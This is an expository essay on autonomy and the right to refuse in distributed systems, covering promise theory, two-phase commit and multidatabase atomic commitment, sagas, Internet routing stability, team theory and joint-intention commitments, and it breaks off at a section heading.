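Enslow and Saponas begin with a policy for the whole system and ask each component to follow it. Mark Burgess, who wrote the system administration program CFEngine, began instead with the individual components in promise theory, which he developed from the mid-2000s. In this theory, a component can promise only its own behaviour, and an outside instruction has an effect only if the receiver has promised to act on it.

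A service therefore takes two promises, one by the server to provide something and one by the client to use it. The carrier's agent can promise to answer every load tender within an hour and to accept up to three loads a day. It can also promise to look for a subcontractor with a truck, but not that it will find one. Similarly, the manufacturer can promise its customer to book a carrier and to look for another if the first one declines, but it cannot truthfully promise that the carrier will come on Thursday.

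Seen this way, a common policy is a set of identical promises, one from each component. This explains how a policy could govern components without anyone being able to impose it. Components can also give up some of their freedom to refuse, as the carrier does with its three loads a day. The contract net fits the theory well up to the award, because a binding bid is a node's promise about its own work.

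But promise theory offers less than Enslow and Saponas wanted from unity of control. A component can break its promise or stop renewing it, and the components share a policy only as long as their promises agree. Promise theory makes this risk explicit but does not remove it. Enslow and Saponas could ignore the risk because they assumed that all components follow the policy, which is reasonable if one group of engineers writes the control software for every node.

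### Does the policy ever forbid refusal?

Enslow and Saponas do not explain what happens when a resource's "full control of itself" conflicts with the common policies. Some notation, which is not theirs, helps distinguish the possible answers.

Let r be a request and s the local state of the component that receives it, such as its load. The common policy assigns to each pair (r, s) a set A(r, s) of permitted responses, and the component chooses one of them. Control is common because all components use the same function A, though their states differ. Each component still decides locally, since only it has access to its own s and A(r, s) may contain more than one response.

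On one reading, A(r, s) sometimes excludes refusal. The policy might forbid a node from refusing work that fits, or let it refuse ordinary work but not urgent repairs. Common control and autonomy can then coexist, because the policy constrains what components do but leaves them a real choice wherever A(r, s) contains both acceptance and refusal.

On the other reading, a component literally has full control of itself, and A(r, s) always includes refusal. The system then cannot guarantee any service, because all the components that could serve a request may refuse it without violating the policy. Adding components does not change this, since they may refuse as well.

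The lack of a guarantee may matter little in practice if refusals are rare and independent. If three servers each independently refuse one request in ten, all three refuse the same request only once in a thousand. But refusals often happen together, because carriers run out of trucks in the same busy week and servers that share users become overloaded at the same time. The policy also does not determine the refusal rate if components are free to refuse as often as they like.

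The table applies the notation to some of the mechanisms above.

| Mechanism | Request r | Local state s | Permitted responses A(r, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight logical coupling | Any service | Any | Accept |
| Capacity example | 5 units | 6 free | Accept |
| Capacity example | 5 units | 3 free | Offer 3 now or 5 later; refuse if the requester wants neither |
| Load shedding | Ordinary request | Overloaded | Refuse |
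| Contract net, announcement | Bid for a task | Eligible | Bid or keep silent |
| Contract net, award | Carry out the task | Has made a bid | Accept |
| Contract net, termination | Stop the task | Under contract | Stop |

In several rows the policy leaves only one response. An overloaded server that sheds load must refuse, and in XFDPS.1 the manager of a file set must reserve a file for the requester whenever the file is available. These components decide locally, but only by applying a rule to facts that others cannot see. If autonomy means self-government, this is hardly enough. A designer who wants autonomous components must let them choose how to respond to some requests, as the contract net does when it allows an eligible node not to respond.

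Enslow and Saponas's text mostly supports the reading on which the policy can forbid refusal. Common criteria for accepting or rejecting a request would have little point if every component could reject everything. The short list of reasonable grounds for a denial also supports this reading. Their statement that a program must be prepared for refusal "in all instances" can be reconciled with it, because a requester does not know the component's state s and must prepare for a refusal whenever some possible state would permit one, even if the actual state does not. On this reading, however, "full control of itself" is an exaggeration.

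Compliance with a rule that depends on s can also be hard to verify. If a node may refuse only when it is full, the requester has to rely on the node's own report that it is full. When the same designer built both components, a false report is a fault that someone will want to repair. But a carrier with its own interests might claim to have no trucks in the hope of a better price. Enslow and Saponas want the system to keep a historical record of its activity, mainly for investigating security breaches. This record could also show whether a node had room when it refused, provided the node did not write the record itself.

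A stop order is a request that a component must always honour, so A(stop, s) contains only "stop" for every state s. A system can have stop orders only if its policy sometimes rules out refusal. The policy must also specify who may issue them, since a component that could stop all the others at will would almost be their master. In the contract net, only a contract's manager may stop it, and any subcontracts end with the contract.

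Even then, the policy can bind only the components that receive the order. Messages take time, and a node that has lost its connection will keep working. Designers can reduce this risk with a time limit like the one on reservations, so that a contractor that has not heard from its manager for ten minutes stops on its own. However, a short network failure can then also stop work that the manager wanted to continue.

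## What can a system not guarantee if its components may refuse?

A stop order requires only one component at a time to obey. Many tasks need several components to act together, and a refusal by one can spoil what the others have already done. Suppose a traveller needs a flight to Lisbon and a hotel room there for the same night. A travel program asks the airline's agent for the flight and the hotel's agent for the room, and each may refuse. Can the program guarantee that the traveller gets both bookings or neither?

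In other systems, each component keeps adjusting its choices to those of its neighbours, with no joint action to complete. The networks that make up the Internet choose routes this way. In such systems, the choices may never settle.

### Both bookings or neither

Database engineers call a unit of work a transaction. It ends with either a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or an abort, which undoes them. Booking the trip is a global transaction with two subtransactions, one in the airline's database and one in the hotel's. *Multidatabase atomic commitment protocols* defines atomic commitment to mean that either all of the subtransactions commit or none do.

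If the travel program books the flight before asking for the room and the hotel refuses, the traveller is left with a useless ticket. Two-phase commit, the standard method, avoids this by having the travel program, as coordinator, collect promises before anyone acts.

In the voting phase, the coordinator asks both agents to prepare. The hotel's agent checks for a free room and may vote no for any reason. If it is willing, it writes the booking to disk with a note that it is ready to commit, then votes yes. The airline's agent does the same for a seat. In the decision phase, the coordinator commits if both votes are yes and aborts if either is no. It records the decision and sends it to the agents, which carry it out.

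An agent that has voted yes must be able to either commit its work or undo it, even after a crash, so it writes a record to disk before it votes. If the hotel's computer fails and restarts, it finds the record and asks the coordinator for the decision. The agent also must not rely on work that someone else may undo. If the room is free only because another guest is cancelling, the agent has to wait until that cancellation is final.

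An agent that votes no can forget the booking at once, since the coordinator can no longer decide to commit. An agent that votes yes gives up its right to withdraw until it hears the decision. If the coordinator crashes after collecting two yes votes, the agents may be stuck. The hotel can't sell the room to another guest or treat it as sold, because it doesn't know whether the coordinator decided to commit. Asking the airline's agent helps only if that agent knows the decision. Engineers call this blocking. *Transaction Management Issues in a Failure-Prone Multidatabase System Environment* (Breitbart, Silberschatz and Thompson, 1992) points out that every atomic commitment protocol can block under some kinds of failure.

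### Three kinds of database autonomy

Blocking is a nuisance within one company, but it is harder to accept when the waiting database belongs to someone else. Around 1990, many researchers worked on multidatabase systems, which let users work with several existing databases as if they were one, while each stays under its own management. *Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management* (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of autonomy that a member database may keep.

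Design autonomy means that nobody changes the local database software to suit the larger system. Changes are expensive, may slow the database down and may break programs that depend on it. In practice this often ruled out two-phase commit, because the software had no command for preparing a transaction. Breitbart, Silberschatz and Thompson knew of only one major commercial product with such a command, Sybase.

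Communication autonomy means that the local databases do not coordinate global transactions among themselves or share control information, such as which transaction is waiting for which. As a result, they can miss a deadlock. Suppose trip A holds a record at the hotel and needs one at the airline, while trip B holds a record at the airline and needs one at the hotel. At the hotel, B waits for a local booking that waits for A. At the airline, A waits for a local booking that waits for B. Each database has information about only half of this cycle, so neither detects the deadlock. The travel program has no information about either local booking, so it has to treat a long delay as a sign of deadlock, and it will sometimes cancel a trip that was merely slow.

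Execution autonomy means that the local database keeps complete control over the transactions it runs. It can abort any transaction at any time before the commit, even while the larger system is trying to commit it everywhere. Breitbart, Silberschatz and Thompson give the example of a global transaction that buys shares through a stock market's database and moves money from a bank's database to pay for them. Either database may abort for any reason, such as the transaction keeping records locked for too long.

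A database with execution autonomy can decline a request, but unlike a bidder in the contract net, it can also accept work, do nearly all of it and then drop it. A component can have one kind of autonomy without another. A hotel, for example, might refuse all changes to its software but still be willing to wait for a coordinator's decision, if its software already allows that.

A database that keeps its execution autonomy cannot take part in two-phase commit, because voting yes means promising not to abort. This does not show whether a different protocol could work without that promise.

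### Why no protocol can do it

Mullen and Elmagarmid (1991) proved in *On the Impossibility of Atomic Commitment in Multidatabase Systems*, a Purdue University report, that atomic commitment is impossible in general if the local databases keep their autonomy, even if nothing ever fails. The abstract of a conference paper with the same title adds that even when all the databases use strict two-phase locking, a common way of keeping transactions from interfering with one another, atomic commitment is impossible if a single system failure can occur.

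The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each database may abort its part until the moment it commits, so none offers a prepared state.
- A commit is final, and the databases commit separately.
- The transactions may be of any kind, so a protocol cannot count on being able to undo or repeat a part.

The core of the argument is that any protocol that lets both bookings become final can also leave the traveller with only one. If the airline's database commits first, the hotel's can still abort, leaving the traveller with a flight and no room. The same problem arises with the firms reversed if the hotel's database commits first. If both are due to commit at the same instant, neither firm can learn of a late abort at the other in time to stop its own commit.

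A protocol could avoid half-finished trips only by never booking anything. More messages would not help, because the hotel's agent may still abort after any message it sends before its commit, including "I am about to commit".

The argument requires only an abort that the rules permit, so it holds even without a crash or a lost message. Databases have ordinary reasons to abort transactions, such as breaking local deadlocks or releasing records that local users need.

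Strict two-phase locking removes some of these reasons. A transaction locks each record it uses and releases the locks only when it commits or aborts, so no other guest can take the room in the meantime. But if the database crashes, it loses the locks and undoes the unfinished booking when it restarts. A local guest may then get the room before the travel program can request it again, and by then the airline may have committed.

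Mullen states in his doctoral thesis, *Atomic commitment in multidatabase systems*, that a system must either restrict which transactions it allows or violate the autonomy of its local systems. Every known approach does at least one of these, and several do a little of both.

### Holding an agent to its vote

The most direct solution is to suspend the right to withdraw for a short time. An agent may refuse until it votes, is bound between its yes vote and the decision, and is free again afterwards. With a working coordinator and a fast network, the binding period may last less than a second.

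Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz recount, without taking sides, a debate over whether database owners would agree to two-phase commit. One camp expected it to become standard. The other replied that some owners would never let an outsider's transaction tie up their records for an indefinite time, even if their software supported it. The first camp answered that modern transactions are fast, and that a human operator can always release one that hangs. But an operator who can do this can abort the transaction unilaterally, which two-phase commit was meant to prevent.

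A time limit has the same problem. Suppose the hotel's yes vote expires at 12:10. The coordinator decides to commit at 12:09 and the airline commits at once, but the message reaches the hotel at 12:11, after it has released the room. A time limit is safe only if the decision is certain to arrive before it expires, which no one can promise on a network that sometimes fails. A longer limit makes half-finished trips rarer but keeps the room blocked for longer when the coordinator crashes.

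The owner can therefore either accept an open-ended wait or limit the wait and give the traveller a guarantee that usually holds. The second option seems reasonable for a hotel room, since the hotel can pay for a taxi to another hotel, but it would be a poor choice for a large transfer between banks.

### Reserving first

A reservation ties up less than a vote does. The hotel's agent first runs and commits its own small transaction to set one room aside, and the airline's agent does the same with a seat. When both holds are in place, the travel program confirms them. If one agent refuses, the program releases the other hold, and neither agent has sold anything.

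The hold is an ordinary committed entry in the hotel's database, so a crash or a local deadlock does not remove it. The database doesn't need a prepare command, and guests can view the room list without waiting. *Reservable transactions*, by Elmagarmid, Jing and colleagues, warns that blocking and long delays under two-phase commit can severely degrade the local database's autonomy, and proposes transactions with reservable parts as an alternative. Mullen's thesis develops a similar protocol, reservation commitment, which requires no changes to the local systems and covers cases that undoing cannot handle. A non-refundable ticket is probably such a case, because the program can hold the seat and delay the purchase until it also has a room.

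Holding rooms leaves some of them idle, just as bidding in the contract net leaves some of a bidder's capacity idle. The hotel must also honour its holds. If it may give a held room to another guest whenever it likes, the argument of the impossibility theorem applies to the confirmations just as it did to the bookings. Reservation therefore still requires a binding promise, but moves it to an earlier step, where it is less burdensome.

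### Undoing what others have done

Compensation lets each agent commit immediately and repairs the result if another agent refuses. For example, the hotel commits the booking without waiting for the airline. If the airline then declines, the travel program cancels the booking with a second transaction at the hotel. A global transaction whose parts can all be compensated is called a saga.

In a slight variant of two-phase commit, the agents try to commit as soon as the coordinator asks them to prepare, then report the result. If all succeed, the trip is complete, and no agent has had to wait for the coordinator's decision. If one fails, the coordinator has the others compensate. This variant is faster than two-phase commit as long as refusals are rare.

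Compensating for a booking by cancelling it may not undo all of its effects. Suppose the program took the last seat on a flight, the airline turned away a second customer, and the program then cancelled. The second customer would have had a seat if the program had never booked one. Airlines accept that this happens. Researchers call this weaker guarantee semantic atomicity, because the program undoes what the booking meant but not everything that followed from it.

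The compensating transaction may also have to do more than reverse the original. If the last booking marked the flight as full, the cancellation must clear that marker. If other systems have copied the marker, someone must correct the copies too, unless the designers keep other global transactions from seeing the booking until it is final.

Some actions can't simply be reversed. If a program has paid money into an account and the owner has already withdrawn it, compensation may mean a penalty charge or a letter from the legal department. Firing a missile is the standard example of an action that nobody can compensate for.

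Compensation lets each agent decide freely whether to book, but it requires the agent to accept any later cancellation. If the hotel could refuse to cancel, the traveller could end up with a room and no flight. In the notation of the common policy, the set of permitted responses to a cancellation must therefore contain only acceptance, as it does for a stop order.

### Trying again

A program can also continue after a refusal by repeating the part that failed. This works for parts that are retriable, meaning they are certain to succeed after enough attempts. Deposits into an account are normally retriable, but withdrawals are not, because the balance may be too low by the next attempt.

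Even a retriable part of a transaction can produce a wrong result if other parts have used its data. *Global Committability in Multidatabase Systems* (Bukhres, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 1993) describes a transaction that moves the entire balance of account *a* into account *b* at another site. Suppose *a* holds 30 and *b* holds 70. The transaction reads both balances, *b*'s database commits the new balance of 100, and *a*'s database aborts its part. Before the program retries that part, a local customer pays 20 into *a*. The retry then empties an account that holds 50, although *b* has received only 30, so the customer's 20 is lost.

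Their remedy is to fix the order in which the parts commit. A part that uses a value from another part may commit only after that other part has committed. In the example, a's database would have to commit first. If b's database then aborted, the program could repeat the payment of 30 without reading a again. Parts of different global transactions must also commit in an order consistent with how each local database orders them. Bukhres and colleagues prove that atomicity can be preserved under these rules, but every part must be retriable. The rules require little of the local databases, though the parts may have to wait for one another.

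### Restricting the transactions

A program can combine these methods if the transaction has a suitable form. Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation, the flight is non-refundable, and the last step credits the traveller with bonus points. The program books the hotel first and then tries to buy the flight, a step that it cannot undo and that may fail even if retried. If the airline refuses, the program cancels the room. If the airline accepts, the program can retry crediting the bonus points until it succeeds.

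In this arrangement the flight is the pivot, the single step on which the outcome depends. The airline remains free to refuse, because every step before the flight booking can be undone and every step after it is certain to succeed. The arrangement does not work for a trip with two non-refundable flights on different airlines unless one airline grants a hold, because the second airline could refuse after the first had sold its ticket.

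If a local database aborts its part of a transaction after the coordinator's decision, a helper program at that site can write the same changes again from its own record. This is unsafe if local users may have changed the data in between, so according to Bukhres and colleagues, global and local transactions must also use different data items. A hotel could do this by setting aside ten rooms that only travel programs may book. The front desk would then have to turn guests away even when some of those rooms were empty.

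A traveller can also relax the goal. *A Multidatabase Transaction Model for InterBase* (Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues, 1990) builds on the fact that several databases can often perform the same task. Its example is a trip that needs a ticket from Northwest or United, a car from Hertz and a room at the Sheraton, the Hilton or the Ramada, in that order of preference. The user specifies which outcomes are acceptable, and the program tries an alternative when a supplier refuses. The tickets cannot be returned, so the airline must wait for a decision on the whole trip, while the car and the room can be booked at once and cancelled later.

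Alternative suppliers make a refusal less harmful without removing any supplier's right to refuse. This trip has two airlines and three hotels to choose from but only one car rental company, Hertz, so its refusal still ends the trip. The program still needs holds or cancellations to clean up after a partly booked trip.

### Routes that never settle

Different companies, universities and governments run the tens of thousands of networks that make up the Internet. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which destinations they can reach and through which other networks. The protocol lets each operator decide how its network ranks and chooses among the routes it receives. A network can also decline to carry a neighbour's traffic along a route by not announcing that route to the neighbour.

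A set of routes is stable if every network is using the route it ranks highest among those its neighbours currently offer. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Timothy Griffin, Bruce Shepherd and Gordon Wilfong, 2002) models this situation mathematically and shows that rankings that look reasonable may have no stable set of routes. A version of its example, called the bad gadget, shows this with only three networks.

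Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination, network 0, and links to one another. Network 1 prefers to reach the destination through network 2 instead of its own direct link, perhaps because that route is cheaper. But it takes that route only if network 2 uses its direct link, since a longer route would be too slow. Network 2 follows the same rule for routes through network 3, and network 3 for routes through network 1.

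To see that nothing is stable, let d₁ be 1 if network 1 uses its direct link and 0 if it goes through network 2, and define d₂ and d₃ in the same way. Network 1 goes through network 2 exactly when network 2 is direct, and the others behave alike. A stable set of routes must therefore satisfy

d₁ = 1 − d₂, d₂ = 1 − d₃, d₃ = 1 − d₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives d₁ = d₃, and the third then gives d₁ = 1 − d₁, so d₁ would have to be one half. In this model a network either uses a link or does not, so there is no solution.

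The table traces the networks' states, starting with one in which only network 1 uses a neighbour. In each state, exactly one network has an incentive to change.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2 | Direct | Direct | 2 switches to the route through 3 |
| Through 2 | Through 3 | Direct | 1 finds its route too long and returns to its direct link |
| Direct | Through 3 | Direct | 3 switches to the route through 1 |
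| Direct | Through 3 | Through 1 | 2 returns to its direct link |
| Direct | Direct | Through 1 | 1 switches to the route through 2 |
| Through 2 | Direct | Through 1 | 3 returns to its direct link, which restores the first state |

No network breaks a rule, no equipment fails, and every network has a working direct link throughout. Each operator's choice is sensible on its own, but the combination keeps the routes from settling. If network 1 alone accepted the longer route through networks 2 and 3, the second state in the table would be stable. Network 3 would still prefer the route through network 1, but the protocol would reject it because traffic would travel in a circle.

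With only two networks that each prefer to route through the other, there are two stable states, since either network can use its direct route while the other goes through it. Timing determines which state they reach. If they always switch at the same moment, they may reach neither, so the existence of a stable state does not guarantee that the networks will reach it.

Operators cannot easily check for such trouble in advance. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a set of rankings has a stable solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large cases. The check would also require operators to reveal their rankings, which often reflect confidential contracts.

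Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong showed that routing is stable if the networks' rankings contain no dispute wheel. A dispute wheel is a ring of networks, like the one in the bad gadget, in which each prefers a route through the next to a route of its own. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable set of routes, and the networks will reach it whatever the timing of their messages.

### Local rules that make routes settle

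Someone would still have to prevent dispute wheels. Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford showed in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (2001) that operators can do this without revealing their rankings, if their policies take a form that follows from the usual contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers exchange traffic between their customers, usually without payment.

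In the simplest version there are three conditions:

- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or a provider.
- It offers its own destinations and the routes it learned from customers to all its neighbours, but offers routes it learned from peers or providers only to its customers.
- No network is indirectly its own provider, so the chain from customer to provider never closes into a circle.

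Within these limits each operator ranks its routes as it likes, and may rank two customers by price, speed or habit. Gao and Rexford proved that the routes then settle into a stable state, and settle again after links fail.

The proof lists the networks so that every customer comes before its providers, which is possible because the chains never close. For a single destination, it first goes through the list from customers to providers. By the time it reaches a network, that network's customers have made their final choices among customer routes, which are the only routes they may offer to a provider. If the network receives any such offers, it takes the best one and keeps it, whatever its peers and providers offer later. The proof then goes through the list in reverse. The networks still without a route choose among their peers' and providers' offers, which are also final.

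The bad gadget cannot occur under these conditions because it would require a cycle of customer relationships among the three networks, which the conditions forbid. If the destination is a customer of network 1, network 1 can prefer the route through network 2 only if network 2 is also its customer. Network 2 can offer its direct route to network 1, its provider, only if it also learned that route from a customer. The same reasoning applies to network 3, so 2 is a customer of 1, 3 of 2, and 1 of 3. If the destination is a customer of none of the three, each network may offer its direct route only to its own customers, so 1 would have to be a customer of 2, 2 of 3, and 3 of 1.

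Under these rules, a network with two providers will not carry traffic from one to the other, even if it has spare capacity and no other path exists. Two providers that have no agreement with each other and no provider in common may therefore be unable to reach each other. The theorem guarantees that routes settle, but some networks may still have no route to others.

It also assumes that operators keep to the conditions and leave their policies unchanged for long enough, neither of which the Border Gateway Protocol enforces. Operators sometimes make exceptions, such as treating a peer as a backup provider, and a combination of these exceptions can bring the old problem back. Operators ordinarily have a financial reason to follow the rules, since they earn money from traffic through customers and pay for traffic through providers.

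### What common rules can repair

A common policy helps in both cases, but in different ways. With the bookings, it helps only if it removes the right to refuse at some stage, whether after a vote, during a hold or when a cancellation arrives. A rule that only lists acceptable reasons for refusal would not be enough. If the hotel may refuse only when it is full, it can still fill up between the airline's commit and its own, and its permitted refusal then leaves the traveller without a room.

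The theorem settles part of the dispute over what Enslow and Saponas meant by full control. If every component may refuse every request at every moment, no set of common rules can provide atomic commitment in general. But two-phase commit can provide it if the policy can bind a component for a limited time, although the protocol can block when something fails. A system can therefore meet both criteria and still book trips reliably only if autonomy is read weakly enough to allow such temporary commitments.

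Routing does not require a binding commitment of this kind. A network may withdraw a route it has announced if its link fails or it finds a better route, and its neighbours then choose again. It may also reject more routes than the conditions require, because removing routes from the rankings cannot create a dispute wheel. The conditions restrict how a network ranks its neighbours and which neighbours it offers routes to, and each operator can apply them by looking only at its own contracts.

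The difference arises because stable routing does not depend on any particular network's consent. If network 2 stops carrying traffic for network 1, the routes can settle on another path or on none. A trip to Lisbon, however, requires an airline and a specific hotel, or at least one from a short list, to accept at the same time. Designers can sometimes bring a booking problem like this closer to the routing problem by adding suppliers and accepting more outcomes, as in the InterBase model. If the task needs one particular component, they have to get a promise that the component cannot take back.

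## Does a shared goal make refusal harmless?

The airline and the hotel refuse bookings for reasons of their own, and a binding promise protects the traveller against that. Components that share a goal can do without such a promise only under demanding conditions, which economists have worked out. Under those conditions, a component refuses a request only when refusing serves the common goal.

### What the receiver knows

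In economics, a team is a group whose members want the same outcome but know different things. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began with this case as a particularly simple form of organisation, and he and Roy Radner developed the theory in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) notes, however, that economists have often used "team" and "organization" as synonyms.

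In the formal version, each member i observes only part of the state of the world s, written yᵢ(s), and uses a rule bᵢ to turn that observation into a decision. The members choose all their rules together in advance to maximise the expected value of a single payoff, which depends on s and all the decisions. Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams* that such a group has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. They only have to work out who should observe what, who should share information with whom, and who should do what.

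The choice is then between a rule that a component obeys every request and a rule that it refuses some. Suppose a job adds 10 to the shared value if the receiver is idle. If the receiver is busy, the job delays other work and lowers the value by a net 5. The receiver is busy with probability 0.4, and the sender cannot tell whether it is busy.

- If the receiver obeys every request, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.
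- If it refuses when it is busy, the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gain averages 2 because the receiver avoids a loss of 5 in four cases out of ten. Each refusal may also cause a loss, since the sender has to look elsewhere, but the right to refuse is still beneficial as long as that loss is less than 5.

The sender could instead ask for a status report before sending the job. A free and perfectly accurate report would also bring the average to 6. If the report is wrong one time in ten, the sender does best to send jobs only when the report reads "idle", which gives an average of 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 5 = 5.2. This example quantifies Enslow and Saponas's argument about stale information.

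In a team, a right to refuse can't make things worse if the receiver uses it well, because the receiver can still choose to accept everything. But a receiver that wrongly turns down a third of the jobs it has room for brings the average back to 4, the same as obedience. The receiver may also know its own load but not how urgent the job is for everyone else. The sender can state the urgency in the request, and in a team it has no reason to exaggerate.

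### When accepting costs the owner something

Now suppose the receiver's owner bears a private cost of 3 for each job the receiver accepts, perhaps for electricity and wear, and gets a share s of the shared value. Accepting a job when idle brings the owner 10s − 3, which is positive only if s is above 0.3. Accepting one when busy brings the owner −5s − 3, which is always a loss. The owner's share therefore determines whether the receiver uses its right to refuse when idle.

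| Receiver's behaviour | When it occurs | Average shared value | After deducting the private cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every job | Obedience | 4 | 1 |
| Refuses only when busy | Right to refuse, s above 0.3 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Refuses every job | Right to refuse, s below 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With a share of 0.2, the owner has its machine decline every job, including those that would add 10 at a cost of 3. Obedience would do better overall, even after deducting the cost. But the owner has no reason to agree to it, because the owner would lose 2.2 per request (4 × 0.2 − 3 = −2.2). Someone would have to impose obedience on the owner or pay the owner to accept it.

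The owner in this example wants the shared value to rise, but it wants even more to save 3. Groves's model leaves such costs out, so an employee who receives a share of the organisation's payoff, however small, acts as a member of a team. Groves concedes that a larger share might reasonably be expected to motivate people more strongly, but puts this outside the scope of his method. He also considers paying employees only when they make the right decision. That would work with any cost, but the head of the organisation would have to know the right decision, which here means knowing whether the machine was idle.

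### One goal and still no agreement

Agents that share a goal and have no private costs can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents of one company, one controlling a truck and the other a crane, have to send both vehicles to the same building site. There are two possible sites. Sending both vehicles to either one is worth 10, and splitting them is worth nothing. If each agent picks a site at random, the vehicles end up together half the time, for an average of 5. Each agent may also refuse the other's proposal because its own vehicle has already left. A simple rule, such as letting the truck's agent choose, raises the average to 10, but someone has to set the rule beforehand. Team theory assumes that the members have already done this, since they choose their rules together.

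They may also settle on the wrong plan. If the second site is worth only 8 and each agent expects the other to go there, neither can improve the result by changing course alone. Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard in general, according to a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans cited in *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*. It is therefore at least as hard as checking whether a set of route rankings has a stable solution. Radner had found an easy special case, in which all the random quantities follow a normal distribution and the costs are quadratic.

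Agents can share a goal but weigh its parts differently. Suppose two agents both want shipments to be fast and cheap, and a detour by air would save four hours and cost 6 more. An agent that values an hour at 2 gains 8 − 6 = 2 from the detour and requests it. An agent that values an hour at 1 gets 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses. More information about the flight would not settle their disagreement, because it comes from how much they value an hour.

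Concern for the goal can even lead members to withhold information. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams* (Blanes i Vidal and Möller) models a team that must choose a project and then put effort into it. A member with evidence against the project the team favours may keep quiet for fear of discouraging the others. The team can then choose that project even though every member privately knows another is more productive.

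Radner's definition also requires common beliefs. Two members with different information can exchange it, but members with different beliefs may read the same information differently. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how a single agent should act for two owners who disagree in this way. They looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by its own beliefs. They proved that such an agent must, at each step, choose the action that maximises

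w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are fixed starting weights, and o is what the agent has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability that the first owner's beliefs assigned to those observations, and E₁[U₁] is what the first owner should now expect to gain, given its own beliefs. P₂(o) and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for the second owner. An owner whose beliefs predicted the observations well therefore gains influence over time. If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in an older result by the economist John Harsanyi.

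In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Suppose both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

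The arrangement is a bet that depends on the loser not backing out. If Bob may refuse once he has seen a red cake, Alice has no reason to accept the bet. Critch and Russell say the benefit depends on the owners being willing to uphold a contract after its implicit bets are settled. The benefit is also partly an illusion, because Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets only 15 on average, less than the value they place on half a cake.

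The theorem has a more attractive consequence for owners with the same goal. Suppose two firms want the same deliveries but rely on different weather models. A shared agent would gradually give more weight to the model that had predicted better. Two separate agents with a right to refuse might keep refusing each other's requests whenever the models disagreed. The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and do not intervene after the agent starts work, so it is of little help to owners who keep separate agents under their own control.

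### What a member owes the others

Drivers in a convoy are doing something together, while drivers in ordinary traffic only coordinate by following rules (Cohen and Levesque, 1991, *Teamwork*). The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy that can fall apart even though both drivers mean well. Driver A leads until driver B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B can foresee this, so he may be reluctant to pull over at all.

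Levesque and his co-authors therefore define a joint persistent goal. It uses mutual belief, which means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents have a joint persistent goal p for a reason q if they meet three conditions:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that each wants p to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true or that q no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal.

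An agent has p as a weak goal if it still wants p and does not believe p is already true, or if it has discovered that p is true or impossible and wants to make that discovery mutually believed. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, add the case in which the agent discovers that q no longer holds.

In the freight example, p could be that the machine parts reach the customer, and q that the manufacturer still wants them delivered. If the carrier's only truck breaks down for good, its agent may stop trying at once, but it is then committed to informing the manufacturer's agent until both agents know that the delivery has failed. The carrier's agent may not drop the goal because it suspects that the manufacturer has lost interest. It also may not drop the goal for a better-paid load, unless the agents included such a case in q. These rules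 are more lenient than two-phase commit, which rules out withdrawal after a yes vote.

None of this limits an agent's freedom to refuse a request at the start. In Smith and Cohen's account, it may refuse for any reason, such as a prior conflicting goal. By refusing, the agent tells the requester that it will never take on the task, and frees the requester from the obligations created by asking. If the agent confirms instead, the request becomes a joint persistent goal. The requester is bound from the moment it asks, so it has to say if it changes its mind. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, contrast this with the request in the FIPA standard for agent messages, under which a requester could drop its intention without telling anyone and the receiver might go on with useless work.

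The weak point is mutual belief. If messages can get lost, the carrier's agent needs an acknowledgement of its warning, the manufacturer's agent needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. They suggest putting an expiry date into q to avoid the problem, though the agents must then agree that the date has passed. They also accept that if one party suspects the other's goals, no joint commitment exists, even if the other party thinks it does. Two firms that bargain over freight rates would often have such suspicions, and so would have no joint commitment.

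### Commitments that others can check

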